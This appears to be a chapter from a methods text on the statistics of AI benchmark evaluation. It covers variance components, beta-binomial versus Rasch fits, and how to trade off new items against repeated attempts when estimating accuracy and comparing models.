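For an average model in the table, the spread σ² is the sum of the item and model-by-item parts, and the within-item variance w is the chance part. One attempt per cell identifies the item part but gives only the sum of the model-by-item and chance parts, which the chapter calls "perfectly confounded".

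Suppose 100 models each attempt an item once and 70 pass. Those marks could occur if each model had a 70% chance of passing, or if 70 of the models always pass the item and the other 30 always fail.

If each model attempts each item only once, adding more items does not show how a model's success rate varies between them. Suppose an item's expected pass rate across models is q, which varies from item to item. In one case, every model has success rate q on the item. In the other, each model either always passes the item or always fails it. Training determines which, with probability q of always passing, independently for each model and item. In both cases, each result is a pass with probability q, independently of the other results given the values of q. Every possible table of results therefore has the same probability in both cases.

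However, the spread can be very different for the same distribution of q. If q has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.10 across items, a typical model has an ICC of 0.42 when all models share the success rate q, and 1 when each model always passes or always fails a given item. The Rasch model assumes no model-by-item effects, so it implies an ICC of about 0.42 in both cases. That figure comes from the assumption, just as the figures for a single model's run came from a prior.

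Adding a separate random effect for each cell doesn't solve the problem, because with one attempt per cell, the effect's variance is another of the redundant parameters that Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh warned about.

A single run can reveal a model's particular strengths if they affect many items. A model that is unusually good at chemistry will pass more chemistry questions than its overall ability predicts. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects. But if a model is unusually good at just one chemistry question, its pass on that question looks the same as a lucky guess.

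An assumed formula may miss broad patterns, such as a separate ability for chemistry. To test for these, Stanford AIMS Lab recommends hiding some cells and predicting them from the rest of the table, which works with one attempt per cell. This test can't detect effects confined to single cells, because the other cells contain no information about them. Detecting those effects requires another attempt by the same model at the same item.

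*Conclusion*, the final chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, reports that the Rasch model and a version that lets item sharpness vary both fit AI benchmark data well. A good fit to one attempt per model on each item is useful evidence about shared difficulty, but it doesn't show that model-by-item effects are small. On MMLU, Messing attributed 10.5% of the variance in the estimated average to differences in how models did on particular items. Averaging over several models dilutes these differences, so they would matter more for any one model's score.

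### Checking difficulty models with repeated attempts

Several studies have fitted difficulty models to repeated attempts, which can separate an AI model's own strengths from chance. NIST used more than one attempt per question in its analysis of 22 AI models on GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard and the multilingual knowledge test Global-MMLU Lite. With the repeats, its mixed-effects models could split the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. NIST needed these repeats to compare the AI models' consistency on the table and logic questions.

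Other researchers have tested whether ability and difficulty explain the results of repeated attempts. Under the Rasch model, each attempt by a given model at a given item passes independently with the probability p from the formula. As an alternative, they tested a beta-binomial version, in which the model's actual success rate on the item comes from a Beta distribution with mean p. The parameter κ sets how closely the actual rates cluster around p, and smaller values allow larger model-by-item effects.

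Suppose p is 0.5 and a model makes four attempts. Under the Rasch model, all four have the same result 12.5% of the time. In the beta-binomial version with κ = 1, this happens 55% of the time. With one attempt, the chance of a pass is 0.5 whatever κ is, so a one-attempt table can't be used to estimate κ.

Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026) compared the two versions using repeated runs of AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial version fit both datasets markedly better. Buran and Čadek describe this as more variability between repeated evaluations than the binomial model predicts. The extra variability is in the number of passes per item, which is very high or very low more often than ability and difficulty would predict. Repeated attempts by the same model at the same item therefore agree more often than the Rasch model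 implies.

The better model hardly changed the ranking of agents (correlation of at least 0.995). But Buran and Čadek found that standard methods, which ignore this extra agreement between attempts, substantially underestimate the uncertainty in comparisons between agents.

*HoF-Bench*, which Buran and Čadek also co-wrote, reports a similar result from four attempts per flaw in each setup. The beta-binomial version predicted held-out results much better than the Rasch model, by 155 units of log probability with a standard error of 21. Allowing some flaws to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply did not improve the predictions further. The formula implies that a small κ means attempts agree more than independent coin flips would. This fits the paper's conclusion that repeated attempts are more correlated than the binomial model allows, although the paper says the opposite about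 κ at one point.

Chance still played a large part in that experiment. Of the combinations of model, setup and flaw with at least one success in four attempts, 62% also had at least one failure.

Luettgau and colleagues independently found the same pattern on the 165 GAIA tasks. They planned ten attempts per task for each model, although the 789 results for GPT-4.5-preview average only about five per task. On most tasks, a model either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Both statistical models they compared gave each task its own difficulty, but the beta-binomial version, which also let success rates vary around the predicted value, fit better.

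In all of these datasets, an analysis using only one attempt per item and assuming the Rasch formula would have underestimated the spread of success rates between items. It would have treated some of each model's lasting strengths and weaknesses as chance, so its forecasts of pass@k would have been too high and its forecasts of pass^k too low.

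## How many attempts per item to run

How many attempts to make at each item depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The table gives the minimum for each purpose.

| Purpose | Attempts per item |
|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy and its standard error | 1 |
| The spread, the ICC or the standard error of benchmark accuracy | 2 |
| pass@k or pass^k without assuming a shape for F | k |
| One item's success rate to within 10 points, if the rate is near one half | about 96 |

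For large k, fitting a Beta distribution to a few attempts per item is cheaper, but the forecast then depends on the assumed shape.

### Measuring a single item

Estimating a single item's success rate takes many attempts because there are no other items to average over. After R attempts, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R), where p is the item's true success rate. If p is 0.5, a 95% interval of ±10 percentage points requires R = 1.96² × 0.25/0.1², or about 96 attempts. Doing this for every item on a 500-item benchmark would take about 48,000 attempts.

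If a model fails an item R times out of R, its success rate may be as high as about 3/R. A model with that success rate would fail R times in a row about 5% of the time. After 100 failures, the rate could still be 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 failures. The formula is too cautious for small R. After five failures it gives a limit of 60%, but the exact limit is 45%. Five failures are a good reason to check whether an item is broken, but they don't prove that it is. Results on other items can narrow the range. In the mixed case, items that fail five times have an average success rate of only 5.5%.

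Comparing systems on one task also takes many attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting the gain from a newer model on a single coding task would take about 21 attempts with each model, and that telling different agents apart on that task would take roughly 39 to 113 attempts with each agent.

### New items or more attempts

With R attempts at each of N items, the average score estimates generalized accuracy with variance

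**(σ² + w/R)/N**.

If the evaluator can afford B attempts in total, then NR = B and the variance is σ²/N + w/B. The second term is the same however the evaluator divides the attempts, and the first shrinks as N grows. So if only attempts cost money, trying as many items as possible once each gives the lowest variance. In the mixed case, one attempt at each of 500 items gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while five attempts at each of 100 items give 4.2 points.

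Mustahsan and colleagues make the same argument with an example of 400 attempts, where the variance between items is five times the variance within items. Four attempts at each of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give a confidence interval formula that treats every attempt as independent. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, that formula would give about ±1.4 points, but they report ±8.7 points, which fits the variance formula above.

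Messing tested different ways of using a fixed number of requests on 200 MMLU questions. Making three attempts per question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the typical error of a plan based on a pilot with 30 questions. That plan used new questions until none were left, then reworded the instructions instead of repeating identical requests. Rewording makes sense when the score is meant to describe performance across different prompts.

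Repeating attempts can reduce the variance only so far. With one attempt per item it is (σ² + w)/N, and with unlimited attempts it is σ²/N. The ratio of the two is

**1 + w/σ²**.

This ceiling is also 1 divided by the ICC. In the mixed case it is 1 + 0.08/0.16, or 1.5, so unlimited attempts at each of 500 items would estimate generalized accuracy only as precisely as one attempt at each of 750 items. The standard error would fall from 2.2 points, with one attempt at each of the 500 items, to 1.8. In the polarised case the ceiling is 1, so repeated attempts would not make the estimate more precise.

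The ceiling doesn't apply to benchmark accuracy, whose variance is w/(NR). Repeated attempts can make that as small as the evaluator likes.

### When items cost money

New items are rarely free, because someone has to write them and check that the marking works. Let c_p be the cost of an item and c_g the cost of an attempt. A benchmark then costs N(c_p + R c_g). For a fixed budget, N is proportional to 1/(c_p + R c_g), so the variance is proportional to

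(σ² + w/R)(c_p + R c_g) = σ²c_p + w c_g + σ²c_g R + w c_p/R.

Only the last two terms depend on R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

**R\* = √(w c_p / (σ² c_g))**.

In the mixed case, w/σ² is 0.5. If an item costs as much as 50 attempts, R\* is √(0.5 × 50), or 5.

The exact number of attempts matters little. With those costs, three or ten attempts per item would give a standard error only 1 or 2% above the minimum. Two attempts would put it about 4% above the minimum, and a single attempt about 12%.

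Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on LeetCode, where w was about 0.28 times the spread. Five attempts per problem would be the best choice if one problem cost as much as about 88 attempts. If problems cost ten times as much as that, using five attempts would make the interval 1.3% wider than the best choice would, and if they cost a tenth as much, 9% wider.

They say that repeats become worthwhile once an item takes as much of the budget as about 3.5 attempts, which is where R\* reaches 1. But the number of attempts must be a whole number, and a second attempt at every item lowers the variance for a given budget only if an item takes as much of the budget as more than 2σ²/w attempts. That threshold is about seven attempts on LeetCode and four in the mixed case.

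### How much repeats gained on LeetCode

Zhou and colleagues measured a median ceiling of 1.34 across the 14 models in their main results, ranging from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited attempts could therefore narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by at most 14% for the median model, 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest ceiling, and about 2% for Qwen-Turbo. After five attempts per problem, chance variation between attempts made up only 6.4% of the median model's remaining variance.

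They conclude that the main reason to repeat attempts on this benchmark is to make it possible to estimate the spread in success rates between items and the error bar for benchmark accuracy, rather than to improve precision.

Repeated attempts can help more on other benchmarks. GPT-4o's ICC of 0.30 on the hardest GAIA questions implies a ceiling of 3.3, so more attempts could reduce its standard error by up to 45%. Zhou and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusion holds at temperatures above the 0.3 they used.

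### Why comparisons gain more from repeats

Wang found that averaging several attempts per question can make comparisons between models much more precise. HumanEval has 164 questions. If the evaluator treats two models' scores as unrelated, and both accuracies are near 50%, the scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging many attempts per question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

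Wang compared two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task and 3.5 when Wang averaged each task's results over five consecutive stages of training.

This is compatible with the small gains on LeetCode because Wang's results concern the difference between two models. When both models attempt the same items, much of the spread cancels out, but the chance variation in their attempts adds up. The ceiling for a comparison is therefore

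**1 + (w_A + w_B) / Var(p_A − p_B)**.

If the success rates of two models in the mixed case have a correlation of 0.9, the ceiling for the difference between their scores is 1 + 0.16/0.032 = 6, compared with 1.5 for each model's own score. The table shows the standard errors for 500 items, in percentage points.

| Attempts per item | One model, generalized accuracy | One model, benchmark accuracy | Difference between the models, generalized accuracy |
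|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The best number of attempts per item also depends on whether the goal is to measure one model or to compare models. If an item costs as much as 50 attempts, the best number is five for measuring one of these models and about 11 per model for comparing them.

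Repeats help less when the models are less alike. If the correlation were 0.5, the ceiling for the comparison would fall from 6 to 2. Most neighboring models on the LeetCode leaderboard came from different developers, while Wang's largest gains came from versions of the same model. Temperature may also contribute, because Wang found that chance matters more in these comparisons at higher temperatures.

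Enough attempts can make even a trivial difference between models statistically significant. Wang imagines two models taking a true/false test, one that answers each question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Repeated attempts would eventually show that the second is better, but taking the majority answer over enough attempts per question would bring both close to 100%.

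When comparing two models on a fixed benchmark, an evaluator needs about 16 × s²/δ² runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points at the 95% level. Here s is the standard deviation of a model's score between runs, which was often about 1.5 points in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified. At that value, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each model, and a 1-point difference takes about 36.

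### Designing a pilot

Two or three attempts per item are enough for a useful pilot. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from different halves of their problems, the estimates differed on average by 0.18 to 0.27 with two or three attempts, and still by 0.16 with all five.

These errors are large for a quantity with a median of 1.34. When Zhou and colleagues used all 99 problems, the 95% interval for a typical model's ceiling was 0.54 wide with two attempts, 0.39 with three and 0.33 with five. A pilot of this size can show whether repeats are likely to help a lot or a little, but can't measure the ceiling precisely.

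Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 attempts per item for a stable ICC, or at least 32 for complex reasoning, mostly because they use the uncorrected variance. They also suggest aiming for a standard error of at most 0.03 for the ICC. In the mixed case, two attempts at each of about 650 items would achieve this. With only 26 items, the number in GAIA's hardest level, the standard error would be about 0.07 even with unlimited attempts.

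A pilot doesn't have to repeat every item. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, used recorded results for 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They had five results for each of 880 tasks and tried to estimate the average of all 4,400 from a sample of 1,100. Their method takes one result from every task and a second from 220 tasks chosen at random, then sets the width of the interval using the number of pairs whose results differ.

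In 15 of the 16 configurations, their intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 results chosen at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Part of this gain came from covering every task. But when they analyzed the same samples with a method that ignored the disagreements, the intervals were typically more than twice as wide. Repeating 440 or all 880 tasks barely increased the advantage over random sampling with the same number of results.

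They also prove that some repeats are necessary. An interval that uses only one of the five results for each task may have to be wide to be valid, even if all five results agree for every task and the estimate is exactly right.

Skipping some tasks to allow more repeats gave wider intervals than random sampling in all 16 configurations, at each of the four budgets tested. In tests with agents where each result combined up to two attempts, the main method gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. Its guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses which tasks to repeat before seeing any results.

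For a rough estimate of w, an evaluator can instead retry only the items that failed. The chance that an item fails once and then passes is p(1 − p), whose average across all items is w. In the mixed case, about 200 of 500 items would fail the first run and about 40 of those would pass the second, so the estimate is 40/500, or 0.08. This takes 200 extra attempts instead of 500, and a model that scores 90% would need only 50.

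Adding the new passes to the score would wrongly raise it from 60% to 68%, which is pass@2 rather than the average success rate. A temporary fault in the first run would make the estimate of w too large, because items that failed for that reason would pass on the retry.

### From the pilot to the published result

Stanford AIMS Lab describes a two-step approach from educational testing: measure the sources of variance in a pilot, then use them, together with the costs, to plan the main evaluation. For a pass/fail benchmark, the procedure could be:

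1. Run the benchmark twice, with the same model, temperature, tools and scaffold as the final evaluation. If that costs too much, repeat a random quarter of the items.
2. Estimate μ, w and σ² from the results for each item. Use them to calculate the ICC, the ceiling and the standard errors for both kinds of accuracy.
3. Decide what to buy next. For generalized accuracy, add items unless they are much more expensive than attempts. For benchmark accuracy or a comparison between similar models, add attempts. For pass@k or pass^k, make k attempts per item or fit a distribution and check its forecasts.
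4. Publish the result of every attempt, labeled with its item, along with the setup and the kind of accuracy that each error bar describes.

Suppose two runs on 500 items produce the results expected in the mixed case. The 95% interval is ±3.9 points for generalized accuracy and ±1.8 points for benchmark accuracy. About six attempts per item would narrow the interval for benchmark accuracy to ±1 point. The interval for generalized accuracy would remain at least ±3.5 points with any number of attempts at these 500 items. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 9,200 items with one attempt each.

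If the pilot repeats only a quarter of the items, its estimates are less precise. With 125 repeated items in the mixed case, the 95% interval for w would run from about 0.05 to 0.11, and the ceiling could be from about 1.25 to 1.9. These ranges are still narrow enough to show that repeats would help only modestly with generalized accuracy.

Publishing results for each item lets readers see which tasks account for a difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one run on five tasks in which one configuration led another by 0.054. A gap of 0.300 on a single task accounted for the whole lead. The evaluator then ran each task three times with each configuration and averaged the repeats into one score per task before comparing the configurations. This left five paired observations, because repeating a task doesn't create a new task.

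Labeling the error bars matters because the two kinds can support different conclusions. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives intervals based only on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Messing found that these intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. After Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and differences between scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16.
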